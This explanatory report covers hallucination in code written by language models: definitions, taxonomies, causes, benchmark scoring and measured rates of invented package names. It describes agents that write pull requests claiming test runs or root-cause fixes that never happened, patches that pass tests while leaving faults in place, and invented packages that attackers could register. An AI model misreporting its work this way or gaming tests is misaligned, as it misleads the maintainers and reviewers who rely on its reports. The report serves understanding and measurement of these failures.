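# Hallucination in Language Models and Trust in Automated Code and Bug Fixes

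## What counts as a hallucination in code?

A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact. In code, it may be a call to a function that no library contains, or a false statement about what a program does. Dasu, Kundu and Tan note in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) that language models now write a large share of production code. Models also repair bugs in code that people wrote, and each repair has to be checked. In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, Michael Pradel, a software engineering researcher at the University of Stuttgart, says that once a model starts to hallucinate, fixing its code can take a developer longer than writing the code by hand.

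### Programs, bugs and patches

A program is a set of instructions, written as source code, that a computer carries out. Programmers divide it into functions, named pieces of code that take inputs (parameters) and return a result. Most programs also rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that programmers install as packages from public registries such as PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of names and parameters through which programs use it. Names must match exactly, so a program that calls a function by a name the library doesn't have will stop at that line.

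A language model produces code the same way it produces prose. It splits the request into tokens, which are short strings of characters, then repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it. This procedure doesn't include looking up names, so unless a tool does that, a real function name and an invented one differ for the model only in how likely each is to come next.

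*Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018) defines a bug as a deviation between what a user expects a program to do and what it does. It distinguishes the failure, which is the unacceptable behaviour someone observes, from the fault, which is its root cause in the code. If a video site plays an adult film to a 15-year-old, for example, that is the failure, and the fault is a missing line, `if age >= 18`, above the instruction that plays the film. A patch is a proposed change to the code, such as adding that line.

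Monperrus calls any statement of what users expect a specification. It can be a document, a logical formula, a user's complaint or, most often in practice, a set of tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. One test for the video site would request the film as a 15-year-old and check that the site refuses. This test currently fails, which reveals the bug. The tests that already pass can reveal whether a patch breaks something else. Much of the research on automated program repair, in which software produces patches, therefore starts with a program and at least one failing test and looks for a patch that makes all the tests pass.

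Such a patch may still be wrong. If someone deleted the film player altogether, the 15-year-old's test would pass, and so would every other test unless one covers an adult requesting the film. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) calls a patch plausible if it gives the right output on every test, and correct only if it eliminates the defect. The paper covers repair tools that predate language models. For one of them, GenProg, 104 of the 110 plausible patches amounted to removing a piece of functionality, as deleting the film player would. Researchers call it overfitting when a patch passes the available tests but leaves the fault in place.

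A patch usually reaches a software project as a pull request, a change that its author submits for review with a written explanation. A maintainer, who helps decide what enters the project, reads it and merges or rejects it.

### How an agent repairs a bug

An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the surrounding software carries it out, and the output goes back to the model as material for its next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the company's coding agent as a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. Researchers often prescribe the order more strictly. The instructions to agents in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) run roughly like this:

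1. Read the bug report and list the steps that reproduce the problem.
2. Install the project and work out how to run its tests.
3. Find the files that bear on the problem.
4. Before changing anything, write a script that reproduces the bug, and run it to confirm that the bug appears.
5. State the problem and how to fix it, then edit the source code.
6. Run the script again, then the existing tests, and revise until all of them pass.
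7. Submit the change with a written pull request.

The fourth step matters most for what follows. A reproduction test should fail while the bug is present and pass once it is gone, so a test that passes from the start can't show that a patch fixed the bug. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) has the agent confirm the failure earlier, before it searches for the faulty code. But an agent that writes its own test can misread the bug report, write a test for the wrong problem, and then write a patch that passes it. The model also writes the pull request, which can describe a test run that never happened.

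### Narrow and broad definitions

Researchers agree that all these failures can occur but disagree about which ones to call hallucinations. The same disagreement exists in research on language models in general. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that only 35% of recent papers in that wider field define hallucination as confident incorrectness, and that many apply the word to very different failures without defining it.

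Narrow definitions of hallucination in code require a conflict with fact. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) starts from a textbook definition, a response "not faithful to the facts of the world", and takes the relevant facts to be existing libraries, their APIs and any context the user supplied. Hallucinations under this definition include missing libraries, functions a library lacks, parameters a function does not accept, and wrong data types. The paper excludes syntax errors, comparing them to grammar mistakes, which break the rules of the language but assert nothing false about the world.

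Dasu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction with a thought experiment, asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to. If a program sorts a list by a well-known method but gets one boundary wrong, the debugger could fix it, so the error is an ordinary one. It could not fix a program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, which does not exist, without removing the import. Their definition also includes false claims about code that runs, such as a comment saying the code does something mathematically impossible. In 43% of the hallucinations they collected, the only thing wrong was a claim in the comments or the explanation.

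Other definitions are broader. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) counts any code that looks plausible but does not run as expected or does not meet the requirements. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) is slightly broader still, counting all functionally incorrect code on the grounds that in practice the outcome matters, not the root cause. This is reasonable for building a detector of bad code, but it makes the term very broad. By the paper's own count, about 78% of the incorrect code consists of logical errors, which need not involve anything invented.

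Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, take a middle position. They define a hallucination as the model failing to retain or recall information, and an ordinary error as the model reasoning badly from information it has. Because nobody can see which of these happened inside the model, they require that the code conflict with an established fact in a way that is visible without calculation. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, also define hallucination partly by its cause, which they identify as overconfident guessing under uncertainty. They concede that it remains difficult to distinguish from an ordinary mistake because both result in wrong output.

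A short program makes the difference concrete. The task, from a standard collection of programming exercises, defines a sequence of numbers. Item 0 is 1 and item 1 is 3. After that, an item at an even place *n* equals 1 + *n*/2, and an item at an odd place equals the sum of the two items before it and the one after it. Here is a simplified version of one of the two faulty solutions that Liu and colleagues discuss:

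```python
def tri(n):
    items = [1, 3]
    for i in range(2, n + 1):
        if i % 2 == 0:
            items.append(1 + i // 2)
        else:
            items.append(items[i-1] + items[i-2] + items[i+1])
    return items[:n + 1]
```

The program works through the places in order. At place 2 it correctly adds a 2. At place 3 it needs item 4, which it has not computed yet, so it tries to read past the end of its list and crashes. This is easy to fix, because item 4 is at an even place and can be computed directly as 1 + 4/2 = 3. Item 3 is then 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. In the table below, only the verdict for Liu and colleagues is one they gave themselves; the other four come from applying each definition to the program.

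| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miranda-Pena and colleagues | Ordinary bug | The program contradicts no library and nothing in the request |
| Dasu and colleagues | Ordinary bug | A debugger could fix it and keep the same method |
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary bug | The code follows the stated rule and gets the order of work wrong |
| Tian and colleagues | Hallucination | The program reads a list item that does not exist |
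| Voronkova and colleagues | Hallucination | The program fails its tests |

The other faulty solution sets item 1 to 1, but the task explicitly gives 3. Liu and colleagues call this a hallucination because it contradicts the request.

Published rates depend on which definition a study uses. Liu and colleagues read 3,120 programs from five models and found hallucinations in 1,134 of them, or 36%. On the same exercises, the models passed the tests only 26% to 48% of the time. A researcher who counted every failing program as a hallucination would therefore report a rate between 52% and 74%, depending on the model, which is up to twice as high for the same code.

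The choice of tasks widens the differences between the figures. Dasu and colleagues gave models only requests that were impossible to satisfy, and report that the models hallucinated on 54% of them. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used ordinary tasks that need a library, and Tian and colleagues selected problems on which models had already gone wrong. The papers also treat hedging differently. When a model warns that a package may not exist and then writes the code anyway, Dasu and colleagues count a hallucination, whereas *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* treats expressed uncertainty as something other than hallucination. Percentages from these papers therefore can't be compared directly, because they don't measure the same thing.

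### Two taxonomies

Tian and colleagues sort hallucinations by what happens when the code runs. They had 17 models solve programming problems, executed the results, and looked for patterns of failure that recurred across models. Four classes came out:

- Mapping hallucinations confuse the type or structure of data. The program above belongs here; so does one that tries to add a number to a piece of text.
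- Naming hallucinations involve variables, attributes or modules that are not there. One of their examples uses a variable `N` without ever defining it.
- Resource hallucinations misjudge the limits of the machine, for instance by loading more data than the memory can hold.
- Logic hallucinations give the wrong answer without necessarily crashing, or collapse into nonsense. In one case a model wrote the same function call again and again until it hit its output limit.

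Liu and colleagues sort hallucinations into three classes by what the code contradicts. The largest class, with 39.6% of cases, conflicts with the user's requirement, such as code that returns "OK" when the task asks for "SUCCESS". Another 25.5% conflict with surrounding code, as when a program uses an undefined variable or mixes commands from two charting libraries. The other 34.9% conflict with knowledge of the world, mostly knowledge of libraries. In one such case, a model was asked for the XOR of two strings of binary digits, which is 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. Its code returned 0 only where both digits were 1, so two zeros wrongly gave 1.

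A computer can apply most of the first scheme, which is a practical advantage. Applying the second took people about 300 hours of reading, though pairs of readers agreed well. The schemes overlap, but each covers cases the other leaves out. Both include undefined variables, under different headings, but only the first includes the crash in the sequence program. Liu and colleagues also count useless statements, which are lines that run but change nothing. Code with such lines can pass every test, and Tian and colleagues' scheme would then miss it.

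The classes also do not match older categories of software defects. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) finds that studies most often report functional and stability bugs, categories that long predate language models, and that researchers attribute a substantial proportion of these bugs to hallucination. An average over all the classes is hard to interpret because error rates can differ greatly between them. GPT-4, now an old model, had an overall rate of 33% on *CodeHalu*, but it went wrong on 86% of the samples that test for faulty logic and 0.6% of those that test for missing modules.

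From here on, this report uses "hallucination" narrowly, much as Dasu and colleagues do, to mean false content that a model presents as fact. In code, that means a reference to something that does not exist, or a false statement about what the code does or what the model tested. A wrong fix is a patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else, whether or not it contains a hallucination. The crashing sequence program is wrong code but not a hallucination. A patch that works but that a maintainer rejects for its style is neither a hallucination nor a wrong fix. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A lookup can expose an invented name, but a wrong fix may contain nothing to look up.

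### From invented names to wrong causes

Dasu and colleagues rank a hallucination as more severe the harder it is to detect and fix, and faulty patches in general can be ranked the same way.

An invented package is an easy case to identify. When asked to use the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a security tip. In the study, 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. A registry search will reveal the error in seconds, and the install command will normally fail anyway. But an attacker who notices which names models invent can register one of them, and the command will then install the attacker's code.

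An invented parameter takes more effort to detect because the library and function around it are real. The Python library `requests` has a function `get` that fetches a web page. A model might write `requests.get(url, retry=3)`, which looks sensible, but `get` accepts no parameter named `retry`. Searching the package registry won't reveal the mistake. Python raises an error only when it runs that line, and tests may never reach it if it is in a part of the program that runs once a year. A reviewer has to compare the call with the documentation or run a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without executing it. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a related error in patches that replace outdated functions, where the model calls a real method on an object that does not have it. To catch that, a checker must first determine the object's type.

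The third case contains no invented name. Suppose the video site now has its age check, and it crashes for accounts with no recorded birth date. An agent writes a reproduction test that opens a film from such an account, confirms the crash, and adds a line that skips the age check when the date is missing. The crash is gone and every test passes, but the fault is in the sign-up form, which still loses some of the dates people enter. The patch also lets children whose dates were lost watch adult films. If the agent writes in the pull request that the patch removes the root cause, that sentence is a hallucination. The code refers only to things that exist, so neither a registry lookup nor a static analyser will detect the mistake. A reviewer can find it only by asking why the dates were missing and tracing them back to the form, which is most of the work of repairing the bug.

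## Why do models invent code and report fixes that do not work?

A model that writes `requests.get(url, retry=3)` has completed a familiar pattern. Many functions that contact a server take a parameter with a name like `retry`, but `requests.get` does not. Some explanations for hallucination start from this difference between what is common in code and what is true of a particular library. Others concern how developers score models and what information a model has when it writes. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination in general by whether they arise in the data, in training or in use, and notes that causes from different stages often combine.

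### Rare and recent facts

In pretraining, developers fit a language model to a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and, among other things, to make fewer false statements. The pretraining text has no labels that mark statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with photographs of pets. An algorithm given millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell the animals apart. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making mistakes however advanced it was, because nothing in a photo predicts the date. Errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because both follow consistent rules, but rare, arbitrary facts follow no such rules.

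Models sometimes write code that uses parameters or packages that do not exist. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task to convert phrases such as "3 weeks" into a Python `datetime.timedelta`, which represents a length of time. A small model named CodeGen wrote `timedelta(year=1)`, but `timedelta` accepts `days`, `hours` and `weeks` and has no parameter for years. The human solution multiplies the number of years by 365 and passes the result as days. In another task, to write a function called `lfu_cache`, the same model imported a package called `_lfu_cache`, which did not exist in that environment.

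Libraries also change after a model's training ends, so its training data covers only the older version. Even when a change comes before that date, old usage can outnumber new usage in the data because old code stays online. Zhang and colleagues count 256,000 lines of Python on the code-sharing site GitHub that read a data file with `yaml.load` instead of the safer `yaml.safe_load`. Models reproduce the unsafe call because how often a form appears in the data affects its probability, whether or not the form is right. The call is real, but many invented ones have the same origin. Coverage of topics is also uneven. In one dataset that the paper cites, 63% of the material deals with computation and 8% with networks.

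### A lower bound on errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the argument about rare facts into an inequality. They imagine a quiz. Half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random, and the task is to say which is which. Any language model can take the quiz. It answers "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above a fixed threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The paper proves that, for any base model trained on error-free text:

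**rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of falsehoods) − δ**

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, whenever δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's fit to the text.

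The inequality follows from the two kinds of mistake a model can make on the quiz. If the model accepts some of the falsehoods, each of them has a probability above the threshold, so the model will also produce it when it writes. If the model rejects valid statements, part of the training text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model gives statements below the threshold about the same total probability as the training text does. Few of those statements can be valid if falsehoods greatly outnumber valid statements, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and falsehoods each make up half of the quiz.

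An invented example shows the size of the effect. Each function in a large set of obscure functions has one real parameter name among 100 plausible ones. A model has learned the name for 80% of the functions and gives all 100 names equal probability for the rest. On the quiz, it wrongly rejects the real name for a fifth of the functions and makes no other mistakes, so it errs on 10% of the items. By the inequality, its rate of false output is at least 2 × 10% − 1/99, or about 19%. The true rate is 19.8%, because the model guesses for 20% of the functions and 99% of those guesses are wrong.

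For facts with no pattern, the paper ties the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many things in a sample turned up only once, many others probably did not turn up at all. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while a stranger's may appear only in an obituary. By analogy, a main function of a popular library is like Einstein's birthday, and an option mentioned on one page of documentation is like the stranger's. The analogy is imperfect because programmers follow naming conventions, which let a model guess right more often than it could with birthdays but also make its wrong guesses look right to a reviewer.

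### Why guessing pays

The inequality applies to base models, and post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

Suppose an agent faces 100 bugs. It is certain to fix 40 of them, and for each of the other 60 it can write a patch with a 10% chance of being right. If it submits all 100 patches, it can expect 46 to be correct and 54 to be wrong. The table shows its expected score under three rules.

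| Points for a wrong patch | Submits all 100 patches | Declines the 60 uncertain bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 40 |
| −1 | −8 | 40 |
| −3 | −116 | 40 |

Under the rule in the first row, the agent that submits 54 wrong patches ranks higher. The paper proposes that test instructions state a confidence threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with exactly a 75% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as declining to answer, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

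Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and other requests from GitHub, which counts a patch as a success if it passes the project's tests. The paper argues that benchmarks like this one should change because a separate hallucination benchmark has little influence while the main rankings reward guessing.

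OpenAI gives figures for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks higher by correct answers, though it made almost three times as many errors. Models with similar accuracy scores can therefore differ greatly in how often they guess. These figures do not show that scoring caused the difference, since the two models differ in other ways. The mathematical result does not show this either, because it concerns the best strategy for a test-taker, not what training actually produces.

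Some model rankings now take guessing into account. In the latest version of its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares models, gives 5% of the weight to avoiding hallucination and another 10% to accuracy on the same factual questions.

### Missing project context

A model can have learned every public library and still lack the code of the project it is working on. Many companies keep their code private, and even in open projects a function usually depends on others nearby. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of 100 popular Java and Python projects, where more than 70% of functions had such dependencies. They call writing these functions repository-level generation, after the repository that stores a project's code and its history.

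In one study, researchers gave six models 230 tasks from real Python repositories and had each model write ten solutions per task. The models saw only a function's name and parameters and a short description of its purpose. Annotators then read the solutions that failed the tests and classified the problems. The researchers used "hallucination" broadly. Of the problems recorded, 43.5% were conflicts with the task's requirements, including missing functionality, insecure code and poor style. Another 31.9% conflicted with general knowledge, mostly about how to call library functions. The remaining 24.6% conflicted with the project itself.

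Many of the project conflicts are inventions in this report's narrower sense. In one project, a model wrote a call to `generate_default_schema`, which did not exist. The real function was named `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`. In another case, a model invented a file path, so the program could not find the archive it needed to unpack. A reader without access to the project could not spot either mistake, because a programmer could reasonably have chosen either name.

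The paper names four likely causes: flawed training data, a poor grasp of what the user wants, gaps in the model's knowledge, and lack of access to the project. It infers these from reading cases, and a single case can fit more than one cause. In one case, the task asked for code that handled both `Time` and `LocalTime` values, but the model wrote a short version that ignored `LocalTime`. The task description mentioned both, so access to more of the project's code would not necessarily have helped.

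One experiment tests the last cause more directly. Before each task, the researchers searched the repository for the ten snippets whose words best matched the description and gave them to the model. With the snippets, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 14.8% of tasks, up from 10.4%. It also stopped calling `self.items.popitem()` on an object that had no `items`, and used the project's own `self.pop()` instead. But the gain was small, and ChatGPT now failed about 30% of the tasks it had solved without the snippets. The researchers suggest that irrelevant snippets acted as noise. Errors about public libraries changed least, probably because the search covered the project's code and no library documentation.

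These rates come from old models, five of which were also small. According to the paper, models at the time could take in only about 8,000 or 12,000 tokens at once, too few for a whole project. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a limit of one million tokens, or roughly 1,500 printed pages, for that model, which was released in September 2026. Agents can also open files as they need them. The token limit is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was, but an agent still has to find the relevant file, and it can't look up a convention that nobody wrote down.

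### False reports of finished work

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a summary of what caused the bug, what it changed and which tests it ran. The model produces this summary the same way it produces code. People who submit patches commonly name a cause and add that the tests pass, so the model is likely to write similar sentences whether or not the agent traced the cause or ran anything. False claims in comments and explanations were also common in the collection by Dasu and colleagues.

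A model can invent an explanation of a bug that is as specific as a correct one, just as it can with an obscure fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard and Llama to 2007 at MIT. Kalai finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Each answer included a title, a university and a year, as a correct answer would. An invented explanation of a bug may likewise name a real file, a real variable and a mechanism that could have produced the crash.

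A false claim about a test run is different because the agent's own record of commands contradicts it. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt. They give the example of asking how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", which DeepSeek-V3 answered with 2 or 3 in ten trials. Looking up more facts would not help, since the question contains everything needed to answer it. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through intermediate steps, spelled the word out and counted one D. Similarly, an agent usually needs no further knowledge to report correctly whether a test run succeeded. A simple program can also check the report by looking in the record for tests that passed after the last edit, but no such record exists for the claim that a patch removes the root cause.

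Long reports leave more room for error. If a pull request makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

Benchmark scoring gives developers little reason to stop models from making false claims about their fixes. SWE-bench scores a patch by running the project's tests, so the model's explanation doesn't affect the result. Training against tests can also reward a model for passing them without fixing the fault. A coding benchmark could penalize false claims, as one for legal work already does. Harvey LAB-AA, listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion.

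A confident false explanation can also misdirect later work. *AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025) describes how programmers get caught in a hallucination loop. An early suggestion is wrong but looks credible, and the code almost works. The programmer asks for an improvement, and each round of advice leads deeper into the same mistake.

### What the AA-Omniscience rates measure

The most widely comparable figures on hallucination in current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists 14% for Command A+, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for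 Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages are based only on the questions that a model did not answer correctly. They measure how often it gave a wrong answer to those questions instead of a partial answer or a refusal. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 59% means that it gave wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30. With 90 correct answers, the same rate would mean about 6 wrong ones.

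A model can therefore answer the most questions correctly and still have a high hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the Artificial Analysis page. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrong, or roughly 69% of those it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% correct and 5% wrong. On these figures, Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a little more than half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

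Rates from other tests can be very different. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that OpenAI first gave the rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. The same model's rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%.

These figures also do not measure how often models write wrong code. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can recall facts, but an agent fixing a bug can open the documentation, and Python will reject a parameter that does not exist as soon as the line runs. The test's makers also removed questions that had become too easy, whereas much everyday code uses well-known functions. A patch may also be wrong without containing a false fact. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon, despite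 its low hallucination rate, scored 51% on FrontierCode, a set of coding tasks judged by whether a project's maintainers would merge the result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56%. Some of the failures may be matters of style, but a low rate of false answers to factual questions does not guarantee an acceptable patch.

### Is hallucination inherent to statistical models?

Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist who works on proving programs correct, says that hallucinations and hallucination loops seem "essential, not accidental" to current AI. He says earlier AI tried to reason logically, while today's systems compute the most likely answer instead of the right one. This can be good enough for translation or medical images, because human experts also make mistakes and a tool that makes fewer is an improvement. Professional software has less tolerance for error. Meyer repeats Edsger Dijkstra's calculation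 that if a system has 1,000 parts and each has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole system has only a 37% chance of being correct. With 5,000 parts, the chance drops below 1%.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model which gives every string of text some probability has some chance of producing a false one. This doesn't establish how often that happens, but their main result is that even under ideal conditions, a base model that predicts text well should hallucinate at a substantial rate on rare facts. They also observe that post-training lowers the rate but makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

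Kalai and colleagues answer the stronger claim with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could respond correctly to everything it covers and output "I don't know" for everything else, so it would never hallucinate. It would also be a poor model of language, with a large δ, so it does not contradict their inequality. A system can therefore avoid false statements without having every answer, as long as it declines when it has none. Declining can be easier for a weaker system. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to estimate its confidence in its answer.

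The measurements support this view more than Meyer's. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to 59% among statistical models of the same generation, and a property inherent in the method would not by itself explain that difference. Developers can also change the rate quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which also answered slightly more questions correctly. Both figures come from an older set of questions, so they are not directly comparable with those for GPT-6.2 Astra.

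Tools weaken the claim further for code. An agent can look up whether a package exists or a function accepts `retry`, instead of relying on what the model learned in training. But it has to do the lookup and act on the result. Kalai and colleagues warn that search is not a cure-all, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Dijkstra's calculation, published in 1970, applies equally to human programmers. Large systems work because people test and correct the parts, which exposes errors and raises the probability that each part is correct. The calculation shows that a small rate of undetected errors adds up. This is the basis of Meyer's case for having a computer prove that generated programs meet their specifications.

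Meyer's worry is more justified for wrong fixes than for invented facts. A refusal avoids a false statement but leaves the bug in place, so an agent that declines often is honest but not very useful. Declining also depends on some sign of uncertainty. Models have such signals internally, and some detectors use them, but a model can assign high probability to a mistaken diagnosis. The agent that skipped the video site's age check would have found no reason to decline in its test results.

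## How often do models name packages and functions that do not exist?

Invented package names are the easiest hallucinations to count because public registries list every real name. In the most careful recent measurement, about 4% to 5% of the packages that models mentioned did not exist. Other studies of invented names report rates as high as 40%, largely because they count different things or test older and smaller models.

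### How researchers count invented packages

A package registry stores each package under a unique name. When a developer types `pip install requests`, `pip` looks up `requests` on PyPI, then downloads and installs it. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to PyPI or npm under an unused name, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

To measure hallucination, researchers give a model programming tasks, collect the package names in its answers and check them against the registry. The rate is usually the number of names missing from the registry divided by the number collected. If 50 of 1,000 collected names are missing, the rate is 5%, even if all 50 are the same name.

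Comparing the names that code imports with a list of real packages can give a wrong count of invented ones. A package's name can differ from the name that programs use for it. For example, code with the line `import yaml` needs the package `PyYAML`. Modules that come with Python need no package. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, but the figure would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted Python's own modules as inventions.

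Registries also grow, so an outdated list makes new packages look invented. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) first checked names against lists from 2025, then against the live registries in November 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Most of the difference came from correct import statements whose names did not match the package names. The rates for all five models tested fell by about a fifth.

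### Rates in 2024 and 2026

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) provides a historical baseline from a test of 16 models on 576,000 pieces of code. Half of the tasks came from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers ask questions, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Few answers contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%, while the open models averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

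The models often repeated an invented name. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. A name that always returns is probably the model's most likely continuation, so making the model's word choice less random won't remove it. Most of the names were not misspellings. Only 13% of the distinct invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and about 9% were real npm packages that the model had placed in the wrong language.

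Churilov gave the same tasks to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the results after the live check. An answer counts as unusable if the model declined the task or returned no code.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
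| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in the first column and best in the second because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the tasks. All the models did better on questions from Stack Overflow than on tasks written by a model, which suggests that the overall rates depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

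The best model of 2026 invents package names about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did. The comparison is loose, though, because Churilov extracted names from the code, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for them. The tasks have also been public since January 2025, so they may be in newer models' training data, which would lower those models' rates. A clearer change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now falls within the range of the commercial models. Small models still do much worse. In the study of eight models, a small Qwen model invented 48,330 of the 100,896 package names it produced.

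These figures do not cover the models of late 2026, or agents that look up names or retry after a failed installation.

### Rust crates and real conversations

The measured rate is much higher for Rust, a language often used for operating systems and browsers. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave six models 2,794 tasks and collected the names of the crates (Rust packages) in the resulting code. Of 48,494 names, 22% matched no known crate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 16%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, at 27%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family.

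But 45% of these cases were parts of Rust's standard library, such as `thread`, that the code treated as separate crates. Without them, about 12% of the names would count as invented. Faulty extraction may also have inflated the count. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are ordinary Rust names with a stray *t* in front, such as `trefcell` for `RefCell` and `thashset` for `HashSet`. Programmers often write a tab character as `\t`, and software that misread it could have added the *t*. The security risk also differs from Python's, because naming a crate in Rust code does not download it. A developer must first list it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`.

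Researchers chose the tasks in all of these studies. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) instead examined code from real ChatGPT conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. The Python code used 1,984 different modules, of which 285 (14%) did not exist. For JavaScript, 21 of 606 packages (3.5%) did not exist. Both rates count each name once, however many programs use it, which makes them higher than they would be if every mention counted. Of the 285 invented Python names, 210 appeared only once, and none appeared in hundreds of programs.

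The researchers then gave five newer models the prompts that had originally led to insecure code. This time, 47 of the 403 Python modules and 21 of the 325 JavaScript packages the models named did not exist. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that newer models invent fewer names and mostly one-off ones, but their figures only partly support this. The share of invented names fell from 14% to 12% for Python but rose from 3.5% to 6.5% for JavaScript, and the two sets of prompts were different. All 21 invented JavaScript names appeared only once. For Python, the paper reports an impossible 132 one-off names among 47 invented ones.

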